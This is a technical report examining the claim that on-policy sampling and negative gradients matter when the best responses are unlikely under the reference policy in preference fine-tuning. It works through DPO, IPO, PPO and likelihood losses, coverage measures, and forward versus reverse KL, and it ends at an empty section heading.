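# Mode-seeking and likelihood-based preference training when the best responses are unlikely under the reference policy

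## Preference fine-tuning and the claim about reward peaks

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of large language models. People, or sometimes another model, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they picked. Developers use it partly because judging two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one. The simplest algorithms only make good answers more probable. Others also make bad answers less probable, or train on fresh answers drawn from the model as it changes. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* and concluded that the simplest ones generally do worse, most of all when the model rarely gave the best answers before fine-tuning.

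That conclusion is about the relationship between what a model already tends to write and what people want it to write, and stating it precisely requires some notation.

### Preference pairs, rewards and the tilted target

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference training. It has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to predict the next word in good example answers.

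A preference dataset consists of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, each containing a prompt, the response people preferred (the winner) and the other response (the loser). In the standard recipe both responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. So the data overlap, meaning how much the responses in the dataset resemble those $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces, differs from task to task.

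To turn choices into numbers, most methods rely on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that people choose between two responses with probability

$$\Pr(\text{people pick } y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip, and a lead of 0.69 gives two choices in three. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. Developers estimate the reward by training a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to minimise $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. The responses with the highest reward for a prompt make up its reward peak.

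Maximising the estimated reward alone would be risky. The reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and a policy that strays far from them can find responses that score well only by mistake. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for leaving $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

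The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price of deviation.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in an appendix. Put both terms under one expectation:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

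The denominator is almost a probability distribution. It only fails to sum to one, so divide it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and call the result $\pi^*$. Then

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its optimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimal policy, which this report calls the tilted target, is therefore the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, also gives this form as the standard result.

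The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the target can favor high-reward responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the ratio $\pi^*(a)/\pi^*(b)$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)$ times $e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$. If $a$ is a thousand times less likely than $b$ under the reference policy, it needs a reward lead of $\beta\ln 1000$, about $6.9\beta$, to be equally likely under the target. At $\beta=0.1$, one of the values Tajwar and colleagues tried, the required lead is 0.69, so people need only prefer $a$ to $b$ about two times in three. At $\beta=0.5$, another of their values, they would have to prefer it about 97 times in 100. The target can thus put a lot of probability on responses the reference policy hardly ever produces, and training then has to move the policy's probability onto them.

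### The losses

Seven methods matter for the comparison. Each formula below is a loss to minimise, with the average over prompts left out.

Three of them are forms of likelihood training. Pref-FT is supervised fine-tuning on the winners only, and it ignores the losers altogether:

$$L_{\text{Pref-FT}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

Best-of-N training draws $N$ responses, scores them, and trains on the top one:

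$$L_{\text{BoN}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x), \qquad y_{\text{best}}=\arg\max_{i\le N} r(x,y_i).$$

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps all the samples and gives the better ones exponentially more weight:

$$L_{\text{RWR}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Two more are contrastive, which means that they compare winner with loser directly. Write $g_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$ for how much more the policy has raised the winner than the loser, relative to where both began. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pushes this gap up, with less force once the policy already ranks the pair correctly:

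$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta g_\theta).$$

The formula comes from solving the tilted target for the reward, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and substituting that into the Bradley–Terry model, where the unknown $Z$ cancels. The policy does double duty as its own reward model, and no separate one is necessary. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) pulls the same gap towards a fixed margin:

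$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(g_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues object that learning from human feedback usually replaces pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards, which is an approximation. Their method, IPO, does not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption. It also penalises a gap between preferred and rejected responses that exceeds its target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A larger $\tau$ in IPO keeps the policy nearer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

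The last two are reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, samples a response from the current policy and moves its log-probability in proportion to a normalised reward $\bar r$:

$$L_{\text{REINFORCE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\bar r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the gradient goes through the logarithm and treats the samples as fixed. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several steps on each batch of samples and limits how much any of them can count once the policy has moved. With $\rho=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the samples,

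$$L_{\text{PPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\bar r,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\bar r\big)\Big].$$

In language-model training, implementations of both usually subtract the KL charge $\beta(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward before normalising.

These differ from the versions in Tajwar and colleagues, which give PPO with a maximum instead of a minimum, and the REINFORCE update with a minus sign where ascent on the reward needs a plus. Both look like slips. The original *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) takes the minimum to get a pessimistic bound on the objective, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also writes PPO with the minimum.

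Tajwar and colleagues say that in theory all these methods aim at the same optimal policy, and that differences appear because data and computation are finite. This overstates the similarity for some of the losses. RWR on samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does have the tilted target as its optimum, since its weights are the tilt. IPO's optimum tilts $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by a response's win rate instead of its reward. Pref-FT falls well short of the tilted target. Each pair contains two draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so a response can be the winner at most twice as often as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces it, and a policy that fits the winners perfectly can at most double that response's probability. Best-of-N training on samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has the same kind of limit, a factor of $N$. If the trainer resamples from the updated policy and repeats, the factor can compound with each round.

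### Two properties that sort the methods

Tajwar and colleagues group the methods mainly by whether they sample on-policy and whether their updates include a negative gradient. On-policy sampling means drawing training responses from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. A negative gradient is a term that multiplies the gradient of a response's log-likelihood by a negative number, which pushes that response's likelihood down. A third column in their table records whether an on-policy method takes more than one step per sample.

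| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| DPO, IPO | no | n/a | yes |
| Pref-FT | no | n/a | no |
| RWR, best-of-N (offline) | no | n/a | no |
| RWR, best-of-N (on-policy) | yes | yes | no |

The paper also tests on-policy DPO and IPO, which are not in the table. These methods sample from the current policy, rank the samples with the reward model, and apply the contrastive loss to the resulting pairs.

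On-policy sampling adds no new human judgements, because the reward model that scores the new responses was trained on the same preference pairs that the offline methods use. Any gain must therefore come from making better use of those pairs, which is why Tajwar and colleagues call their result surprising.

REINFORCE has a "yes" in the last column because of reward normalisation, although its loss has no term for a losing response. Trainers subtract the batch mean from each reward and divide by the batch standard deviation, mainly to reduce noise. For example, if four sampled responses have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.16, so the normalised rewards are roughly −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39. The update then pushes down the probability of the first two responses, even though their raw rewards were positive. RWR with $\beta=1$ would give the same four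 responses weights of 0.40, 0.63, 1 and 4.0, and push all of their probabilities up by different amounts.

I would not read too much into this column for the on-policy rows, however.

Because probabilities sum to one, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over samples from $\pi_\theta$ itself is zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the expected REINFORCE update unchanged (apart from a small effect of estimating the mean on the same batch), and dividing by the standard deviation only rescales it. These operations do change the noise in each step. The same holds for the first step of on-policy RWR, whose weights are all positive. On a fixed dataset, the samples no longer come from the policy being trained, so the average is no longer zero, and pushing down the likelihood of some responses changes the policy that training moves towards.

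### The claim

The main finding in the preprint abstract by Tajwar and colleagues is that approaches using on-policy sampling or a negative gradient generally outperform offline and maximum-likelihood objectives. The conference abstract has "and" instead of "or". "Or" fits the experiments better because they test on-policy sampling and the negative gradient separately before combining them.

The reward peak enters as a condition on how much this matters. Both ingredients are "especially important", the introduction states, when high-reward responses lie in less likely regions of the reference policy. Call a task with such a peak a far-peak task, and one whose peak already has a good deal of probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a near-peak task. The practical advice then has three parts:

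- On a far-peak task, on-policy sampling is generally beneficial.
- If the preference data is also skewed away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (low data overlap), an explicit negative gradient helps as well.
- On a near-peak task, "offline supervised methods can work well", and neither ingredient may be needed.

The wording is hedged throughout, and it is weaker than the claim that contrastive and reinforcement-learning methods do better only on far-peak tasks. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the negative gradient. In the advice above, it links the gradient's benefit to skewed data, but in its summary of the offline experiments, it links the benefit to the far peak itself. Applying the claim therefore requires distinguishing peak distance from data overlap.

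The proposed explanation is that both ingredients make training mode-seeking, so it concentrates probability on some of the good responses, while likelihood training is mode-covering and tends to spread probability over all of them. Together, the claim and its explanation rest on four premises, which the following sections test in turn.

1. Reward peaks can be called near or far. Tajwar and colleagues propose a divergence between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\exp(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, but leave open which divergence and where "far" begins. Any single long response is improbable under any model, so the choice has consequences.
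2. Contrastive and on-policy methods are mode-seeking. For reinforcement learning this follows from the identity above, in which maximising $J$ is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. For contrastive methods the paper's lemma is weaker: it guarantees that some suitable choice of losers exists for which the gap between winner and loser grows at least as fast as it would without the downward push.
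3. Mode-seeking updates move probability to far peaks faster. The premise concerns speed, because a policy flexible enough to match the target reaches it under either kind of objective if training runs long enough. It is also the premise most open to doubt. The gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for a given response carries a factor of that response's current probability, which at a far peak is close to zero.
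4. The experiments show the predicted pattern. They run from a toy problem with known rewards, through language-model tasks that reward a particular response length, to real preference data. Only in the first two kinds did the experimenters set the distance of the peak themselves. For real preferences they inferred a far peak from earlier work showing that preference labels favour much longer responses.

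## What it means for a reward peak to be unlikely under the reference policy

Tajwar and colleagues describe each task by two conditions. C1 is how well the reward aligns with the reference policy, which they allow to be measured by "any probabilistic divergence" $D(\pi_{\text{ref}},\exp(r^*))$. C2 is the data overlap, which they measure by the average density of the dataset's responses under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

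A reward peak's distance and its overlap with the reference policy can vary independently. The paper's synthetic language-model tasks cover a near peak with high overlap, a far peak with high overlap, and a far peak with low overlap. No task has a near peak with low overlap, so these experiments cannot show whether low overlap matters when the peak is near.

As a running example, suppose a model answers a prompt at three lengths and people like shorter answers. It gives a long answer 90% of the time, a medium one 9% and a short one 1%, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}=(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.01)$. The rewards, in the same order, are $(0,\,0.5,\,1)$, so the short answer is the reward peak. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people then pick the short answer over the long one 73% of the time.

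### What C1 leaves open

A divergence compares two probability distributions, so $\exp(r^*)$ must first be normalised to sum to 1. In the example its values are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, which sum to 5.37. Dividing by the sum gives $q=(0.19,\,0.31,\,0.51)$, and then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,q)$ is 1.27 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Normalising also removes any constant added to all the rewards.

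C1 depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying them by five changes $q$ to $(0.01,\,0.08,\,0.92)$ and raises the divergence from 1.27 to 4.45 nats, although the reference policy and the ranking of the answers stay the same. This is defensible for a true Bradley–Terry reward, because the fivefold scale means that people pick the short answer over the long one 99% of the time. But a hand-written reward such as "minus the number of words" has no natural unit, so C1 changes if the experimenter counts in hundreds of words instead.

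The choice of divergence matters even more. Suppose the short answer becomes ten thousand times rarer under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, one in a million instead of one in a hundred, and the medium answer takes up the spare probability. The peak is now much further away in any ordinary sense, yet $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,q)$ only moves from 1.27 to 1.31, because it averages over answers from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and short ones contribute almost nothing to that average. With the arguments swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ goes from 2.07 to 6.70. So "any divergence" is too broad, since reading $D(\pi_{\text{ref}},\exp(r^*))$ as a KL in the order written gives a measure that is nearly insensitive to what C1 is supposed to detect.

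With real text, the normalised $\exp(r^*)$ also puts almost all its probability on gibberish. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models work with) allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and almost all are gibberish. If gibberish has a reward 20 below that of the best answer, each such string has only $e^{-20}$, about two billionths, of the best answer's weight, but gibberish outnumbers sensible text by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The normalised $\exp(r^*)$ therefore has an enormous divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whether the peak is near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ or far from it. The tilted target avoids this problem because it starts from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives gibberish very little probability.

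### Four kinds of unlikely

A plainer measure is the probability that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ puts on the peak. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define the response coverage of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt $x$. The fraction is the expected number of draws until the first optimal response, so smaller is better. In the example it is 100. Since the definition averages reciprocals, a few bad prompts can dominate it: if the peak has probability 0.5 on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is about 10,000. A task can therefore be near-peak on most of its prompts and still look terrible by this measure.

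In the example, the best response is only mildly unlikely, meaning it is rare but still appears in samples. Best-of-N sampling misses the short answer 37% of the time with 100 draws and about 1% with 460. Huang and colleagues bound the average miss rate over prompts by $\mathcal{C}_{\pi}/N$. Drawing this many samples is practical for a trainer with a reward model.

If the short answer instead has a probability of one in a billion, a run that draws a million responses has a 0.1% chance of sampling it even once, which is practically zero for training. On-policy sampling does not help by itself, because until the policy changes, it samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier proofs that use such a case, a choice between two actions where the starting policy is unlikely to sample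 the better one. Any learner that starts there, online or offline, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the temperature of the tilted target. The far-peak claim can therefore hold only for peaks that sampling can reach, either directly or through intermediate responses that already earn a somewhat higher reward. Which peaks those are depends on the sampling budget as much as on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

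A response can also be missing from the preference data, which is different from being unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Twenty pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ contain 40 answers, and with probability 0.67 none of them is short. The policy may well produce short answers later, during on-policy training, but the reward model would then be scoring a kind of answer that was not in its training data. Conversely, suppose another model wrote the dataset, with long, medium and short answers in proportions $(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.8)$. The average density of these answers under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.11, against 0.82 for a dataset that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote itself. The overlap is low by C2, even though most of the answers are the best response. C2 alone therefore does not show whether the peak is in the data.

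Responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never produces are a particular danger for offline contrastive methods. *The Importance of Online Data*, by Song, Swamy and colleagues, gives an example with three responses, of which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces only two. DPO's implied reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If $\beta=0.2$ and this reward is too low by 0.02 on both of the responses that occur, the policy's probability on those two shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$. The remaining 9.5% has to go to the third response, about which nothing is known. The DPO loss does not change, because both ratios fall equally, but the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is infinite. A real network never assigns exactly zero probability, so in practice the divergence would be finite, but probability could still shift to the third response.

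The last kind of unlikeliness is harmless and comes from the length of the text. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has probability $0.5^{200}$, about $6\times10^{-61}$, even if it is a perfectly ordinary answer for that model. Suppose the prompt is a yes-or-no question, the right answer is yes, the reward depends only on that, and the model argues for yes in half of its essays. The reward peak then has probability 0.5, although any single essay in it is extremely unlikely to come up twice. The probability of a peak should therefore be summed over the whole set of responses, as in the definition of $\mathcal{C}_\pi$. Length also distorts C2's average density, because a few very short responses can determine the average for the entire dataset.

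Dividing by the probability under another distribution is a second way to remove the effect of length. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model $\hat\pi$ for a distribution $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

the share of $\pi$'s responses that $\hat\pi$ makes at least $N$ times too rare. KL is the mean of the logarithm of this ratio and the coverage profile describes its tail. In a graph-reasoning task where they varied the length of the sequences, the final KL between the training distribution and the model grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile did not depend on it. A large KL over a long text may thus be the sum of many small per-token differences, and Best-of-N can succeed in spite of it.

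To compute the probability of a reward peak, we must decide which responses belong to it. This is easy when each response is scored as right or wrong. But a neural reward model gives almost every string a slightly different score, so the highest reward may belong to a single string, whose probability is negligible on every task by the arithmetic above. A sensible fix is to count all responses within some tolerance $\delta$ of the maximum reward. In the example, the peak has probability 0.01 with $\delta=0$ and 0.10 with $\delta=0.5$, so how unlikely the peak is depends partly on how much reward one is willing to give up. Estimating these probabilities for a real task is a separate practical problem.

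### A far peak with a near target

Training with a KL charge aims at the tilted target instead of the peak, and $\beta$ decides how far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that target lies. For the three answers:

| | Long | Medium | Short | KL from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Target at $\beta=1$ | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 nats |
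| Target at $\beta=0.2$ | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1.67 nats |

To get the lower row, multiply each reference probability by $e^{r/0.2}$, which is 1, 12.2 and 148.4. The products are 0.90, 1.10 and 1.48, and their sum is $Z=3.48$. The KL follows from $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})=r/\beta-\log Z$, averaged over the target:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta}-\log Z=\frac{0.584}{0.2}-1.247\approx1.67.$$

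At $\beta=1$ the target makes the short answer 2.5 times as likely as before, little more than the doubling that Pref-FT can reach at best. At $\beta=0.2$ the target makes the short answer 43 times as likely. The reward peak is equally far from the reference policy in both cases, and C1 is also the same because it does not contain $\beta$.

The probability of the peak does limit how far the target can be from the reference policy. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is never more than $\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{peak}))$, here $\log 100=4.61$ nats, and approaches that value as $\beta$ goes to zero. A likely peak therefore guarantees that the target is close to the reference, but an unlikely peak doesn't guarantee that it is far away. Tajwar and colleagues say that poorer alignment between reward and reference requires more deviation from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is right if $\beta$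 is fixed and small enough. Their wording is also defensible because they regard the unconstrained optimum of the reward as the ultimate goal. The peak's probability is the relevant quantity for that goal, while the target's divergence from the reference is more relevant to how far a particular training run has to move the policy.

### Concentrability and coverage coefficients

Tajwar and colleagues call C1 analogous to a concentrability coefficient, a notion from reinforcement learning theory that they credit to Munos and Szepesvári. In its simplest form it is the largest ratio between the probability a policy gives a response and the probability of that response under the distribution that supplied the data:

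$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

The largest ratio between target and reference limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves. Suppose the model has a mean squared error of 0.01 on answers from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. All of that error could come from the 1% of answers that are short, if the model misjudges each by a full point. Under the target at $\beta=0.2$, short answers make up 43% of the total, so the mean squared error rises to 0.43. It grows by a factor of 43, which equals the largest ratio. At $\beta=1$ the error would grow by a factor of 2.5.

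C1 is only loosely similar to concentrability, because it compares $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the exponentiated reward, whereas concentrability compares a policy with the data. When the data don't come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the two comparisons can give opposite results. For the dataset with proportions $(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.8)$, the largest ratio between the $\beta=0.2$ target and the data is only 3.2, so the data are good enough to judge the peak even though it is just as unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as before.

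Theorists also differ about which policies need a bounded ratio. Song and colleagues assume the data come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and distinguish two assumptions. Global coverage requires a bounded ratio for every policy, and they prove that without it DPO and IPO are not guaranteed to give a good result. The global constant is 100 in the example, but for long text without further restrictions it is extremely large. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain reverse KL of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is enough for reinforcement learning that uses fresh samples and penalizes KL.

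A policy can stay close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in KL and still have a large ratio at some responses. Song and colleagues calculate that within a KL limit of $\varepsilon$, the ratio at a response can be as large as $\exp(\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x))$. With a limit of 0.1 nats, a policy can give 1% probability to a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces less than once in two million draws. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses local coverage to analyse its own method, and lists it as a separate assumption because the KL constraint does not imply it.

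The largest ratio is a pessimistic measure, because it treats each response as unrelated to all others. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) replaces it with a generalised coverage coefficient, the smallest $C$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\Delta_\pi(x,y)^2\big]\le C\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\Delta_\pi(x,y)^2\big]$$

holds for every candidate policy $\pi$, where $\Delta_\pi$ is the error in the reward that $\pi$ implies. This can be finite even when the data contain no instance of some response. If every candidate reward rises in a straight line from long to medium to short, then data on long and medium answers settle the value of short ones. The target in that framework is also different. It is proportional to $\exp(r/\gamma)$ for a constant $\gamma$, with no factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which at $\gamma=1$ is the distribution C1 measures against.

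| Measure | What it compares | With what |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | normalised $\exp(r^*)$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
| C2 | responses in the preference data | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
| Response coverage | the set of best responses | any chosen policy |
| Coverage profile | a distribution one wants to match | the model |
| Global coverage | every policy | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the data source |
| Local coverage | policies within a KL budget | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the data source |
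| Generalised coverage | reward errors under the target | reward errors under the data |

Kim and colleagues use a relative of the generalised coefficient that compares how widely the target and the sampling policy spread over a fixed set of response features. It is at most the largest density ratio. With $n$ preference pairs from the initial policy, the worst-case error of any offline learner, measured as KL from the target, shrinks no faster than this coefficient divided by $n$. If the batch size exceeds a similar coverage threshold, each on-policy DPO update moves the policy to a region with better coverage, so the next batch contains more information and the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and fresh preference labels that follow the true reward. Tajwar and colleagues collect no fresh labels, so sampling a short answer more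 often does not correct their reward model's errors about it.

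## Forward and reverse KL, and which way each moves probability

KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure how far a policy is from its target. For a single prompt, write $q$ for the target and $p$ for the policy in training. Then

$$\text{forward: }\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse: }\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

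Forward KL averages over responses from the target, so it becomes very large when the policy hardly ever produces something the target produces often. Reverse KL averages over responses from the policy. It becomes very large when the policy often produces something the target hardly ever does, but a good response that the policy never produces adds almost nothing to it. Forward KL is therefore called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of a distribution. Tajwar and colleagues base their explanation on these terms but apply them to a different situation from the usual one.

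### A policy too simple for its target

The usual demonstration fits a single bell curve to a target with two humps. Let the target be an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3, and compare two candidate fits:

| Fit | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve, centred at 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow curve on one hump, variance 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

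The wide curve is the best single bell curve under forward KL. It covers both humps, but its highest point is midway between them, where the target's density is 45 times lower than at its peaks. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve, which misses half of the target and fits the other half almost perfectly.

This picture is common in work on distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) plots it with the caption "capacity mismatch", and *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) has a similar plot. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) traces the picture to a 2005 paper by Minka and warns that a student with limited capacity may be overly diffuse.

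The trade-off exists because a single bell curve cannot match a target with two peaks. A policy that can match the target exactly does not face it, since both divergences are then zero only at $p=q$. *SelecTKD* (2025) proves this for distillation and concludes that the two objectives differ only in the path they take to the optimum. Tajwar and colleagues agree that both would eventually reach $q$, but argue that even when the policy can represent the target fully, reverse KL moves probability onto some of the good responses within a few gradient steps. They consider behavior before convergence the relevant case because practitioners often stop training early to prevent overfitting, and the loss rarely reaches zero.

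Other papers doubt that the difference is confined to early training. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) attributes the early-training view to Wu and colleagues and disagrees, arguing that reverse KL has an advantage because of how it fits the structure of language models. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) questions the bell-curve picture. It finds that forward KL leaves the student's entropy (how spread out its choices are) above the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence, on average, and that reverse KL lowers the entropy only as long as the student can mimic the teacher. In the bell-curve picture, by contrast, reverse KL narrows the fit because the curve can't match its target.

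### Which losses minimise which divergence

Tajwar and colleagues prove two lemmas that connect the two divergences with the training methods. They show in Lemma 6.1 that on-policy reinforcement learning and on-policy weighted likelihood both minimise reverse KL to the optimal policy. For reinforcement learning, this follows from the identity $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, because $Z$ does not depend on the policy.

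To cover weighted likelihood, the proof assumes that it has the same loss, which is not true of RWR. On samples from the current policy, the expected RWR gradient equals the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which has no KL penalty. If each round fits its weighted samples perfectly, two rounds produce a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$, which overshoots the tilted target. In the three-answer example at $\beta=0.2$, the short answer would have probability 0.94 after two rounds, compared with 0.43 in the target.

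Including the KL charge in the reward does not rescue the lemma either. The weight then becomes $e^{r/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which equals $Z\pi^*/\pi$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]=\sum_y\pi^*(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

So weighted likelihood on the policy's own samples, with the charge included, minimises forward KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses the same reweighting to get an unbiased forward-KL gradient from tokens the policy generated, for an anchor model whose probabilities are available. The source of the samples and the divergence to minimise are separate choices, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* also notes.

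Lemma 6.3 is about offline weighted likelihood and holds up better. Suppose training maximises $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ on samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with non-negative weights $F(y)$. Define $\tilde\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)F(y)/Z_F$, where $Z_F$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The loss is then

$$-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)F(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)=Z_F\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+H(\tilde\pi)\big],$$

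and the entropy $H(\tilde\pi)$ does not depend on the policy. Offline weighted likelihood therefore minimises forward KL to $\tilde\pi$. The text that introduces the lemma describes the divergence as one from the optimal policy, but $\tilde\pi$ is the tilted target only if $F$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. (For contrastive losses Tajwar and colleagues have only Lemma 6.2, the weaker result about suitably chosen losers.)

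### One step of gradient descent

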